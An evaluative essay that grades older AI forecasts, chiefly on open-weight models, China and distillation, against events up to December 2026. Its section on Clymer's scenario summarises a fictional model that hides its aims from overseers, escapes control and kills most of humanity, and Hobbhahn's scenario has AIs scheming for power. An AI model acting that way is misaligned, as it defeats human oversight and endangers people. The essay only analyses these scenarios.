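Chinese chatbots were less advanced than the best American ones in December 2026, as Kokotajlo had predicted, although the gap was only a few months. Chinese models also spread beyond their supposed territory. South Korean developers and American companies built heavily on them. Russian developers used them too, including T-Bank, a Russian bank that made its T-Pro model by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 further.

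The political differences were also smaller than in the story. Collier told Kokotajlo that models from different countries, including China, gave very consistent answers on many controversial questions. A Chinese developer had told her that the Communist Party's influence was a crude outer layer and the models underneath reflected their training data much as other models did. When the weights are public, foreign developers can try to remove that layer, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1.

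### Whether cost was the obstacle

In the story, people split into separate territories because they object to each other's censorship and because large ideologies attract still more followers. Cost helps explain only why the territories are few and large, since small blocs can't afford good AI.

Cheap models should therefore have produced more territories, each with its own chatbot and rules, but Western users did not divide into even a few separate internets. The price had fallen far enough that a single congregation could have paid for its own chatbot. In February 2023 the researcher David Rozado fine-tuned one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models into a chatbot with conservative opinions for less than $300. Stanford's Alpaca, built on downloadable weights a month later, cost less than $600.

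China and Russia do have partly separate internets, but their governments created them by law, and the price of language models had little to do with it. China was blocking foreign websites long before 2021, and Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram in March 2022, after it invaded Ukraine.

The closest real counterpart to the Christian Coalition may be Gloo, an American company that makes software for churches. In January 2025 its chairman, Pat Gelsinger, told TechCrunch that Gloo's engineers were running DeepSeek's R1 and that the company had decided not to pay for OpenAI's models. A Christian organization therefore had its own AI, running on a model then only months behind the frontier, but its customers kept using the same internet as everyone else.

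Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, rented its technology instead. In August 2025 its owner launched an AI search tool that ran on Perplexity's service. When Axios tried the tool, the answers drew mostly on conservative news outlets. Truth Social could therefore keep its own politics, whereas a small firm in Kokotajlo's story has to accept the politics of the supplier whose model it rents.

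In his interview with Collier, Kokotajlo also attributed the failed prediction to politics rather than cost. In 2021 many technology companies leaned openly to the left and moderated accordingly. He expected them to start using AI for this, which would drive conservatives to build their own spaces. Instead they moderated less, and some switched sides and supported Trump. Gab, Truth Social and Bluesky attracted users who disliked the larger networks, but he said this "didn't need the technological push".

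One could reply that the model was only part of the expense. A bloc that wants its own internet also needs engineers, chips, payment systems and many users, and downloading a model provides none of these. The more advanced propaganda in the story depends on those users because it learns from their reactions. Kokotajlo told Collier that a company would have to measure whether it was really changing people's minds and then train on the result, and that Google had more of the necessary data than OpenAI.

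Open-weight models show that the price of the model did not hold the blocs back, but the rest of the system may still have cost too much. The history of X makes that less likely. Elon Musk bought X, then called Twitter, in 2022 and later founded xAI, which built the chatbot Grok. He had the money, the users and the model, yet X kept many of its left-wing users. Kokotajlo said that he would have claimed success if the split between X and Bluesky had gone further. This is one imperfect case, since Musk may never have wanted a separate territory, but it fits the simpler explanation that most people prefer to be where everyone else is.

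Kokotajlo is less sure that he was wrong about propaganda itself. He thinks AI propaganda may be as widespread as he predicted without anyone noticing, because the people who run it don't publish their results. The prediction about territories still fails, because they would be hard to miss if they existed.

### Most people still rent

The story is more accurate about how people get their AI. Kokotajlo predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots in 2026. He told Collier that the number was already in the billions, and she described ChatGPT as dominant among ordinary users. Businesses also rely heavily on closed models, which handled a little over two thirds of AI requests through the hosting company Vercel in June 2026.

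Kokotajlo wrote that using Google's models would be a lot easier than building a system from scratch. Hosted models were easier for most firms, though Google was only one of many suppliers. Even customers who choose an open-weight model often pay a host to run it, because the largest ones need more hardware than a small firm owns.

But renting an open-weight model differs from the arrangement Kokotajlo described. If the host raises its prices or adds a filter, the customer can move the same model to another host or run it on their own machines. A customer renting a closed model has to switch to a different model, and may have to rebuild their product around it. Most people did rent, as Kokotajlo predicted, but many had alternatives that the small businesses in his scenario lacked, so the verdict is *partly right*.

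### What earlier evaluations missed

Jonny Spicer wrote the most systematic evaluation, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, in February 2025. Spicer spent about an hour grading the predictions for 2022 to 2024, mostly by intuition, with a few quick searches. The yearly results, with the totals corrected, were:

| Year | Predictions graded | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
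| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on the last. Spicer reported an average score of 1.43, on a scale where a wrong prediction scores 0, an ambiguous one 1 and a correct one 2, but the rows in the table average 1.34. Spicer revised several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, which may explain the difference.

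None of the predictions that Spicer quotes is about openness. The closest is the line about companies fine-tuning and distilling in 2024, which describes what companies do with models they already have. Kokotajlo wrote nothing about open models in those three entries, and his argument about renting is in the 2026 entry, which Spicer did not grade. Extracting predictions from a text is a poor way to notice what the text omits. Spicer also tried the method with OpenAI's o3-mini, which found 23 valid predictions, but the same limitation would apply.

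Alexander's list of errors in *Introducing AI 2027* has the same gap. It covers the chip controls, the date at which AI mastered Diplomacy and the predicted wave of propaganda that didn't arrive. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) concludes that the story's technical forecasts held up and that most of its political and cultural ones did not. Open-weight models are hard to place in either group because their quality is a technical matter, but they became good and plentiful partly because Meta, and later several Chinese companies, made a business decision to give them away.

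Kokotajlo did not bring up open models when he reviewed the story. In the interview, he and Collier discussed at length why the separate internets had failed to form. They did not consider that a political group could by then download a good model, which would have been the most direct test of his argument about cost.

He had an earlier opportunity in the comments on *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, which appeared a month after DeepSeek released R1. He wrote there that the Mormon prediction "totally didn't happen". When another reader asked what he would change most in his predictions for 2025 and 2026, he said he would put less emphasis on video games.

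## "Situational Awareness" (June 2024)

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024, soon after OpenAI dismissed him. He argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, that superintelligence would follow by about 2030, and that the US government would be running the effort before then. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) describes the $1.5 billion hedge fund Aschenbrenner built on the essay and his influence from Silicon Valley to Washington.

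Kokotajlo left open-weight models out of his 2021 story, while Aschenbrenner explicitly forecast that they would fall well behind. As *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* points out, he still treated open source as a side note that would soon stop mattering. But much of his advice to the US government rests on the same reasoning, so the forecast is more important than its few paragraphs suggest.

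### The passages on open models and China

In his first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner wrote that open models had kept up because companies used to publish their best training methods, which newcomers could follow. By 2024 the leading companies had stopped publishing them, and he expected open source to "have a much harder time competing".

He put this more strongly in his security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*. He called the open models of the day "pretty good" but predicted "far more divergence" between labs, between countries, and between the closed frontier and open models.

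The most specific forecast is in a footnote to *The Project*, his chapter on government control. He thought people overrated the importance of open source in the run-up to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He expected two or three leading players, because computing clusters would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and the best methods would be secret. He thought developers would still release models "a couple years behind" the leaders, which would help spread the benefits of AI. He also argued there against releasing everything, because China would get American superintelligence for free and rogue states could use it to make weapons.

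Chinese developers appear mainly in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. Aschenbrenner ranked their models level with those of second-tier American labs at best, and thought many were copies of American open releases. Yi-34B, for example, had essentially the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 with a few lines of code changed. Yi-Large, another Chinese model, matched GPT-4 more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. He warned against dismissing China, because it could outbuild the United States and steal the algorithms. He did not consider that Chinese companies might publish the best open models themselves.

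### How secrecy was supposed to produce a lead

The argument starts from Aschenbrenner's estimate that the computing power used for the largest training runs was growing about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) a year. He estimated that better algorithms added roughly another 3.2-fold gain a year by getting more capability from the same chips, so "effective compute" at the frontier was growing about tenfold a year.

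For a long time, outsiders could get the algorithmic half of progress from published research, including the transformer (the design behind modern language models), the best balance between model size and training data, and many smaller improvements. A model's quality therefore depended mostly on how much money and how many chips its developer had. Once the leading labs stopped publishing, outsiders would have to discover new methods themselves, and Aschenbrenner thought universities were now contributing surprisingly little.

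He also expected developers to hit a "data wall", because the largest models already used most of the good text on the internet. The leading labs were working on ways past it, including synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. A developer without these methods would be unable to get past the wall by buying more chips.

He concluded that American algorithmic secrets could soon be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. By comparison, he thought export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold.

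At his growth rates, these multiples translate into time. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer with the same chips is one year behind if it has a tenfold disadvantage in methods, and two years behind if the disadvantage is a hundredfold. The second figure matches the "couple years" in the footnote. A developer with fewer chips would be further behind.

This lead would last only if the secrets stayed secret, and Aschenbrenner expected them to leak. He predicted that without much better security, American labs would lose key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Rivals could hire researchers, listen to gossip at parties or simply steal files. He cited a Google engineer who had copied confidential documents into a notes app and uploaded them as PDFs. (A jury convicted the engineer, Linwei Ding, in January 2026.)

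Aschenbrenner disagreed with people who thought stolen methods would be of little use without practical know-how. He argued that Chinese companies already knew how to run large training jobs, and that someone could explain the missing recipe in a one-hour call. But a recipe that short may also be fairly easy to rediscover, especially once a competitor's product has shown that it works.

### Five verdicts and two readings

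| Element | Claim in the essay | Label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether capable open-weight models exist | They are "pretty good" in 2024, and developers keep releasing them | Stated | Right |
| How near the frontier they are | The gap grows to a couple of years | Stated | Wrong |
| Who releases them | Nothing on future Chinese releases | Silent | Material omission |
| What outsiders do | They use older open models to spread the benefits of AI | Stated | Right, though vague |
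| Politics and security | China catches up by stealing secrets unless the labs lock down | Stated | Partly right |

The forecast looks better or worse depending on how broadly one reads it. On a narrow reading, Aschenbrenner predicted only that the very best models would stay closed. On a broad reading, he predicted that open models would fade and that secrecy would give the United States a lasting lead.

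The narrow reading was right. In mid-2025, *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* reported that the top closed models were American and that the top open models were Chinese and close behind. It named closed models from four American companies, slightly more than the two or three players Aschenbrenner expected. Closed models were still ahead in December 2026, when the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months.

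The closest thing to an exception came in July 2026, when the voting website Arena ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 first in six of seven key categories, according to the Washington Examiner's *China’s ‘open source’ AI isn’t a gift — it’s a Trojan horse*. But Arena's votes record which answers people prefer, and open models were about four months behind on average that year on Epoch AI's general index.

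Aschenbrenner was closer to the truth here than Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, LeCun said that open source models were surpassing proprietary ones, as quoted in OODA Loop's *China’s love of open-source AI may shut down fast*. Still, Aschenbrenner's narrow forecast took little foresight, because the best language model had been closed since GPT-3 in 2020 and he predicted no change.

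The broad reading was wrong about open models. Even the longest of the recent estimates, eight to ten months on private tests, is less than half of "a couple years". Aschenbrenner expected the gap to widen, but it narrowed. At his growth rates, a three-month lag equals a 1.8-fold disadvantage in effective compute, and an eight-month lag equals a 4.6-fold one. Both figures are well below the tenfold disadvantage he expected from secret methods alone, even though they also include the effect of having fewer chips. Labs have unreleased models, but these would have to be another four to nine months ahead to bring the gap to tenfold.

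OpenAI's o1 was a more direct test of Aschenbrenner's reasoning. He expected reinforcement learning to be one of the methods that would get a lab past the data wall, and he hoped America could keep such methods from China. OpenAI used it to train o1, which it previewed in September 2024 with most of the reasoning hidden. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 130 days later, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. If this was the kind of secret he had in mind, it gave OpenAI a lead of about four months.

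He also assumed that any developer with a valuable method would keep it secret. In a footnote he joked that American labs no longer shared their advances with American researchers, only with Chinese ones. But several Chinese companies then released their own models and published many of their methods. By 2026 developers in South Korea and the United States were building on Chinese models, the reverse of the copying he had described.

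The United States did keep a lead, but possibly for another reason. In the *AI 2027* story, China stays three to six months behind through 2028, and the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives the reason as "in a word: compute". American export rules limit China's access to the best chips, and would do so even if every lab published its methods. Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity after it launched Kimi K3 fits this explanation.

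### China caught up, but by which route?

Aschenbrenner's forecast for China is easy to confuse with his forecast for open models. He thought the United States would be far ahead if its labs protected their secrets, but he expected that on their existing course they would not, and that China would then match American capabilities. Nobody imposed the lockdown he wanted, and Chinese developers came within months of the frontier, so this part of his forecast counts in his favour.

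*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), an essay that compares his forecasts with events up to May 2026, credits him with predicting that capabilities would spread but says he got the channel wrong. Chinese developers learned from published papers and by reverse-engineering finished products. Espionage may also have helped, and the lack of known cases is only weak evidence against it because successful espionage rarely becomes public. But DeepSeek did not need theft to make progress, and its own papers explain much of what it did.

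Others also overestimated how much theft would matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy in which smuggled chips and stolen technology keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. The actual gap in released models was smaller than even the one-to-two-year estimate.

The other half of the Chinese strategy Aschenbrenner described, outbuilding the United States, was less evident. One commenter on a 2026 evaluation of the essay thought that China's total AI spending was still tiny by American standards and that Beijing was hindering its own companies by discouraging imports of Nvidia chips. China had become more competitive without the national mobilization that Aschenbrenner thought it would need.

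### How earlier evaluators graded the essay

Nathan Delisle's June 2025 audit compared the essay's figures for computing power, algorithms, investment and electricity with public data. He found that the data roughly supported the predicted pace, though individual models fell up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend. He did not grade the forecast about open models, but his section on algorithms is somewhat relevant to it.

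Delisle could count only published improvements, such as better optimizers and cleaner training data. He estimated that together they had made training 3.5 to 10 times more efficient since GPT-4. He spread this gain over 15 months, but GPT-4 was 27 months old by then. Over 27 months, the gain is 0.24 to 0.44 orders of magnitude a year, compared with the 0.5 that Aschenbrenner expected from all algorithmic improvements, secret or published. If the estimate is even roughly right, anyone could still get about half or more of the expected progress by reading papers. The estimate may be too high because, as one reader pointed out, most optimizers reported to bring large efficiency gains are never shown to do so in big training runs.

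Jamie Harris published a broader evaluation in March 2026. He had Claude check the essay's main claims against current evidence and had Gemini criticize the results. He initially said little about China, but added a section on it after a commenter objected. Aschenbrenner's clearest miss was revenue. He expected a large technology company to be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, but the most generous figure Harris found was about $60 billion.

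*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, from June 2026, identifies a different prediction as the clearest miss. It grades eight predictions and marks three on track, two open, two too early to judge and one wrong. The one marked wrong said that open source would fade while proprietary algorithms gave the United States a durable advantage. As evidence against it, the scorecard places DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max three to six months behind the frontier.

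The lag may have been longer, since in April the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, according to the Washington Examiner. Qwen 3.7 Max is a doubtful example, because Alibaba had offered earlier Max models, such as Qwen3-Max, only through its own servers. Neither changes the verdict, because eight months is still far short of two years.

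The scorecard's author disclosed that AI had probably written more than 30% of the post and that Claude had helped gather the evidence for each verdict. The author also runs a website that keeps the grades up to date, and admitted wanting people to see it. The scorecard uses the word "fade" for what Aschenbrenner predicted, and Claude had described the forecast in almost the same terms in a reply posted under Harris's evaluation, so the two assessments may share a source. Aschenbrenner's own wording was milder, since he expected older open models to remain useful.

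The scorecard lists two conditions that would return the forecast to "open". One is that the lag passes about 18 months for two frontier generations in a row. The other is that someone shows that open models owe much of their performance to distillation, and closed developers then find a lasting way to block it. Eighteen months is a fair threshold for a forecast of "a couple years", and the lag in December 2026 was far shorter.

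One commenter accepted that the forecast was a miss, but not a clear one. They wrote that open models were still far behind, and not close enough to make an arms race less urgent. They added that investors would not be putting so much money into frontier companies unless those companies had a real advantage.

The author replied that investment shows only that frontier companies reach a capability first. Aschenbrenner's geopolitical argument requires rivals to go without it, but a lockdown "buys time, not denial", the author wrote, if rivals can download something similar a few months later.

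The author is right about investment. A company can make a lot of money from a three-month lead, especially if it also has good products and plenty of chips. The commenter has the stronger argument about the arms race, at least on Aschenbrenner's premises. Aschenbrenner thought the race would be most dangerous when the lead was only a month or two, because nobody would have time for safety. Good open models bring competitors closer to that situation. They would make the race less urgent only if having the best model mattered less than he believed, and the size of the lag doesn't show whether it does.

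### What distillation does to the forecast

OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of training on their models' answers, and DeepSeek has denied copying o1's reasoning. If copying does explain much of the Chinese progress, people could cite that for or against Aschenbrenner's forecast.

The defence of "Situational Awareness" is that open models perform well only because their developers copy earlier closed models. On this view, American labs are still making the discoveries, and open-model developers would stall if the closed labs stopped releasing models.

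But Aschenbrenner predicted that others would be left far behind, and a rival that can cheaply copy each advance does not stay far behind for long. The scorecard uses this reading. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) also argues that copying undermines American companies' investment in AI. They were spending about $700 billion that year on data centers and chips in the hope that each advance would pay for the next. If copying does undermine this, the leading companies might eventually be unable to afford to stay ahead.

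Aschenbrenner's forecast made an exception for leaks, but the leaks he described were of methods and weights, through spies, thieves and talkative employees. Distillation doesn't require leaked methods or weights, and vetting the lab's staff does not prevent it. One of his proposed measures was to isolate even the data centers that run finished models from outside networks. That would stop distillation by ending public access to the model, which few companies could afford.

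Distillation therefore supports the narrow reading and counts against the broad one, unless closed developers can sell their models and still prevent copying. Several kinds of evidence would help show how much open models depend on distillation.

The most useful test would be whether open models fall further behind when closed developers hide more of their models' reasoning or restrict access. If the lag grew, open models must have been relying on copying. OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning was a small test of this kind, and R1 still arrived quickly. A stronger test would use a closed model that almost no outsider could query. If an open model matched it within a few months, it would have done so mostly without copying.

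Release dates also limit what copying can explain. A public closed model first matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's score around 1 September 2026, and Moonshot was selling access to its model 52 days later. That is long enough to fine-tune a model on a rival's answers but very little time to train one of that size from scratch. Moonshot could still have used answers from older closed models.

Some improvements can't be copied from a chatbot's answers, because the answers don't reveal how the network behind them is built. DeepSeek developed a way to reduce the memory a model needs for long texts, and a way to divide a model into many small parts and use only a few at a time. Epoch AI considers both real innovations, according to the scorecard. DeepSeek must have got these ideas from its own work or from published research.

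A developer could measure the effect of distillation directly by training two copies of the same base model, one with a closed model's answers and one without, and comparing them on private tests. This would be expensive with frontier models, and the companies best placed to do it have little reason to publish the result.

Open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, but this gap is harder to interpret. It would appear if the models had copied familiar answers through distillation without gaining the underlying ability. Training towards public benchmarks would also produce it, even without distillation.

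On the evidence so far, copying probably helped Chinese developers but does not account for most of what they achieved. R1 is the strongest evidence for this.

### Which policies need the broad reading

The plan to lock down algorithmic secrets is the part of "Situational Awareness" that depends most on how long rivals take to rediscover a method. Aschenbrenner wanted researchers vetted, monitored and eventually moved into secure government facilities, because he thought their secrets would soon be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. If rivals can rediscover a method in four months, the same precautions achieve much less.

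Less disruptive precautions could still be worthwhile. Aschenbrenner considered the objection that security might slow a lab's research by 10%. On his figures, the lab would lose 0.05 orders of magnitude of progress a year, or about 18 days at the frontier. Measures that delayed competitors by a month each year would more than make up for that. The case is weaker for his more extreme proposals, which would probably slow research by more than 10% and could drive away foreign researchers.

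The case for protecting the weights of the best models depends only on the narrow reading. As long as those models are closed and better than anything people can download, stealing them gives a thief something new. If good open models are available, the theft saves the thief months rather than years. But Aschenbrenner was mainly worried about someone stealing an automated AI researcher just before progress accelerated sharply, when a few months could matter a great deal.

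The safety plan in "Situational Awareness" calls for a US lead of about two years, so that the country could pause for perhaps six months to make sure superintelligence was under control and still be ahead. If the lead over open models were three months, they would overtake the leaders during such a pause. If it were the eight to ten months found on private tests, the leaders would have two to four months left. These figures assume that open developers keep advancing at the same speed. If they depend on distillation, they would have less to copy during the pause and would slow down too, which is one practical reason to find out how much they copy.

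He also hoped to persuade other countries to give up their own superintelligence projects in exchange for a share of the peaceful benefits. That offer would be less attractive to a country that could soon download a similar model. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* raises the related problem that states could limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium, whereas anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make more copies. Advanced chips are more like uranium because they are scarce and hard to make.

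The case for export controls therefore doesn't depend on the broad reading. If methods spread quickly, chips account for more of any lasting lead. Aschenbrenner supported the controls but thought algorithmic secrets would matter much more, whereas the record since 2024 suggests that the controls matter more.

He expected the government to take over the labs by 2027 or 2028, so that forecast is not yet due. He gave several reasons for a takeover and said that security alone was in some sense sufficient. That reason is weaker if secrecy delays competitors by only months. He also argued that a private chief executive should not command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, which does not depend on how good open models are. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* disputes that military value implies government control, since private companies supply much of what goes into American bombers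 and submarines. The government could protect the military uses of AI without running the whole industry.

The case for the takeover also depends on when AGI arrives, whatever happens to open models. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, rightly argued that drastic steps such as nationalizing the labs would be unnecessary if AGI were a decade away, although some of his reasons for doubting the 2027 date, including the claim that language models cannot reason, have held up poorly.

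Aschenbrenner advised against openly releasing the best American models, so that China couldn't use them. Holding them back can still preserve a lead of some months, but it no longer keeps good open models out of circulation, because Chinese companies publish their own. Just Security's *Open Source AI* recommends instead that Western companies lead in open models so that other countries don't build on Chinese ones. A company can pursue both aims by keeping its best model closed and releasing a weaker one, as Meta did with Muse Wonder and Muse Spark.

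## Four shorter scenarios written before and after major open releases

Open-weight language models surprised people who follow AI closely in March 2023, when Meta's LLaMA leaked, and again in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. If such surprises shape what forecasters write, scenarios published just afterwards should give open models a larger role than scenarios published just before.

Four personal scenarios allow a small test. Marius Hobbhahn's *The next decades might be wild* appeared on 15 December 2022, eleven weeks before the leak. Ruby, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, published *What 2025 looks like* on 1 May 2023. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, posted *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* in February 2025. Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (2025) describes the release of R1 and received a reader's comment in March 2025, so it appeared within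 about ten weeks of that release.

### Hobbhahn: a Nazi chatbot and a stolen drug model

Hobbhahn imagined that enough computing power for transformative AI would become available around 2036. In the 2020s AI changes digital work but not much else, and by 2030 an AI personal assistant is as ordinary as Google was in 2022. The 2030s bring mass deployment, working robots and AIs that scheme for power. By the 2050s AIs do almost everything better than people, who have effectively given up control, and the future depends on whether the AIs' goals are good.

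Hobbhahn wrote before LLaMA, but public models have a clear role in his scenario. Before 2030, some companies and collectives call for the democratization of AI and release many powerful models that nobody has audited. He stresses that nobody can reverse these releases. Governments in the scenario are too busy with scams, privacy complaints and lawsuits to pass any foundational law.

He also describes a YouTuber who used to work on language models and who fine-tunes a publicly available one on Nazi texts, then connects it to a Twitter account, hoping to make a popular video. A prominent right-wing figure shares one of its posts overnight. By the time the YouTuber wakes up, the bot has taken more than 10,000 actions in eight hours, insulted over 1,000 people and incited violence. The YouTuber goes to prison for a couple of years.

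This is a good description of what outsiders can do with open weights, but it took little foresight. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber with a doctorate in machine learning, had already fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from 4chan's politics board and used it to run bots that posted there about 15,000 times in a day. Hobbhahn's scenario moves the experiment to Twitter and adds a prison sentence. The best-known real case of a chatbot praising Hitler on that site came in July 2025 from Grok, a closed model made by the site's parent company.

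The story is set in the 2030s, when a drug company refuses to release a valuable model for designing medicines. Hackers steal it and publish it in the name of democracy, and someone else uses it to make a pathogen, which they release at Dubai airport. About 1,000 people die. The outbreak ends only because the virus kills its hosts faster than it can spread, and a slightly different one could have killed up to two billion people. No major law follows, and within a week news outlets are covering other stories.

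The predicted dates for the theft and the pathogen have not yet arrived. Hobbhahn was right that companies and volunteer groups would release many powerful models in the 2020s and that nobody could recall them. He was too pessimistic about the law, since the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, although the act exempts many open models from some documentation rules. He also went too far in saying that nobody would audit the models. AISI and others test the leading ones, but often only after the weights are public.

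The narrative for the 2020s doesn't estimate how far public models trail the frontier. It mentions China in the dispute over Taiwan's chips, but not as a source of free models. Neither omission matters, because Hobbhahn's claims about misuse don't depend on the size of the lag or the developer's nationality.

### Ruby: one sentence about LLaMA

Ruby set out to write a story that felt quite plausible, not necessarily the most likely one. In 2023 companies build GPT-4 into their products. In 2024 AI becomes an issue in the American election, China's government spends heavily on catching up, and GPT-5 comes out and disappoints. By the end of 2025 GPT-6 handles people's email, taxes and medical questions, unemployment is between 10% and 20%, and American intelligence agencies have custom models. The story is unfinished and ends with a placeholder.

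The entry for 2024 mentions open weights in one sentence, in which OpenAI has trained its models not to work as propaganda bots, but people can find "pretty good alternatives elsewhere", such as fine-tuned versions of LLaMA. Most people then give up on online discussion because a bot might have written whatever they are reading.

Ruby's reasoning about access was right. A company can train its own model to refuse requests, but this doesn't stop someone who has another model's weights, as the Russian network CopyCop later showed with Llama 3.

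The effect on public discussion was much smaller than Ruby predicted, and people did not stop arguing online. Alexander remarked in *Introducing AI 2027* that a rise in AI propaganda had failed to appear. He was discussing Kokotajlo's story, but the remark applies here too. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content on politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified during that year's major elections. However, Meta could count only what its fact-checkers caught, and it had an interest in a low number.

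Ruby thought, according to a footnote, that GPT-3 had already been good enough for a convincing Twitter bot, and that the difference in 2024 was that far more people knew it. On that view, people would have lost trust even if LLaMA had never leaked.

Two other passages suggest open models but don't require them, so neither counts as an implied prediction. One describes a 2024 market for models fine-tuned to help with medical school and entrance exams, but a customer could get that fine-tuning through a closed company's service. The other describes sexual companions from developers with fewer scruples than the major labs, who could be running private models.

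Open models have disappeared from the story by its 2025 entry. When users try to get round GPT-6's rules, the system detects many of the attempts and disables their access. The American government gets the help it wants by secretly putting pressure on OpenAI. Ruby does not consider that users who lost access could download another model, though R1 was available from January 2025. China is racing hard in the story but isn't giving its models away. Leaving out open models is a material omission because OpenAI controls access to the most important AI in the story's last year. It counts once, even though it concerns both access and China.

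Ruby partly recognized the problem in a comment after posting, writing that it would have been good to discuss other models, including how capable they were and what people used them for.

The comments also show that Ruby held some of the details loosely. A reader offered to bet up to $600 that American unemployment would stay below 10% in every month of 2025 (it stayed below 5%). Ruby declined, saying the unemployment figure was part of a scenario that didn't seem too unlikely and was not necessarily a prediction to bet on.

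### Clymer: a takeover with closed models

In Clymer's takeover story, a fictional company called OpenEye trains a model that improves rapidly, hides its aims from the people overseeing it and escapes their control. The model then provokes a war between the United States and China and kills most of humanity with engineered pathogens.

According to *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”*, Clymer's story never mentions open source or open models. But the same post wrongly says that *AI 2027* never mentions open models, so the critic may have missed a similar line in Clymer's story.

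All five elements provisionally count as silent. The critic describes the story as a contest over closed models held by one or two leading labs and governments, and the main plot doesn't require anyone to download a model. A passing mention of open-weight models would not change the assessment much.

How much this omission matters depends on how fast the leading model improves. Clymer's scenario requires one model to get so far ahead that nobody can stop it. If that model makes years of progress in a few months, a free model three months behind would be no obstacle, and leaving it out hardly weakens the story.

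If progress were closer to its actual pace in 2025 and 2026, many people would have models nearly as capable as the one that escapes. Some might use them for defence, and others might cause a disaster first. But Clymer's claims assume faster progress, so the omission does not materially affect them.

### Laine: free models that are good enough

Laine's story is by far the longest of the four, and one reader reported spending almost 90 minutes on it. In it, coding tools make software very cheap in 2026, and by 2030 most office workers do little except oversee AIs. Robots take over manual work in the 2030s, while the United States and China come to dominate the world. By 2040 AIs run an enormous automated economy, and the humans who nominally own it no longer understand it.

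Open models appear in more than a dozen passages, and some of the most important concern business. In Laine's scenario, Meta and DeepSeek trail the leading labs in reasoning throughout 2025 and 2026 but give away models that are "good enough" for most purposes. OpenAI is especially exposed because it relies on consumers. It plans to be the first to build something like an AI office worker, and so turn its technical lead over open source into revenues of more than a tenth of world GDP.

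Hobbhahn had written that in the 2030s a one-year lead could bring complete dominance of the market, because customers would pay a great deal for the better model. In Laine's scenario, many customers don't need the best model. Events so far are closer to Laine's scenario, since open models had nearly a third of Vercel's traffic by mid-2026 despite trailing the frontier by months. Hobbhahn's claim is about the 2030s, however, so it can't be scored yet.

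Laine also puts the gap between the labs and open source at no more than a year from 2025 to 2027. That has been right so far, even on private tests. The figure appears in an aside about security, in which Anthropic protects its weights well, so attackers turn to OpenAI, but the small gap limits how much a thief can gain.

He was less accurate about how the gap would change. He expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to extend their lead over other developers after 2025, because reinforcement learning was becoming more expensive and was easy to get wrong. In hacking, at least, the lag of open models shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. His forecast of the distance to the frontier is therefore *partly right*.

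The same verdict applies to his list of developers. In his scenario, xAI and DeepSeek continue to release open models alongside Meta, and DeepSeek leads the Chinese industry. By 2026 Alibaba's models had far more downloads than DeepSeek's, and Moonshot had the best open-weight model. Meta kept its strongest models closed. OpenAI tries to stay ahead of free models in the scenario, but it also released its own in August 2025.

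Laine's forecasts of government policy held up better. In the story, Chinese leaders privately consider stopping DeepSeek from publishing its models but let it continue, mainly so that the rest of the world will build on Chinese AI. The United States also decides against legal restrictions, partly because China has none and partly because its own secret defence projects use closed models anyway. Neither government restricted open releases in 2025 or 2026, and both officially encouraged them. Laine was predicting that existing policies would continue, which is easier than predicting a change, but a new American administration had just taken office and could have changed them.

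One reader objected that China's government had not come to the subject late, since it had adopted a national AI plan in 2017 and strong Chinese open models were part of that policy. The plan did list open source among its principles. But DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its early history seems closer to Laine's version, in which the party decides after R1 has already brought China good publicity. There is no public evidence of the debate he describes.

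In this story, people fine-tune multimedia versions of Llama to produce sexual pictures and sound and, in 2026, video. India's software industry builds products on Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models to replace its outsourcing business, but it lacks data centres. Both forecasts resemble real events. People commonly used open weights to make sexual images, though hobbyists mostly used Stable Diffusion and later image models, not Llama. The Indian start-up Sarvam AI released a fine-tuned Mistral model in May 2025. The verdict is again *partly right* because the models and the scale differed from the forecasts.

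Many of the later passages are about governments that lose control of something because an open model exists:

- The United States tries to keep tools that prove software correct from spreading to China, but by 2027 and 2028 open-source developers are only about six months behind.
- South Korea bans personalized AI companions in 2027 and the European Union makes their users register, so heavy users switch to open models.
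- Russia stops using China's AI censorship system in 2028 and builds a worse one from open models and old Chinese chips.
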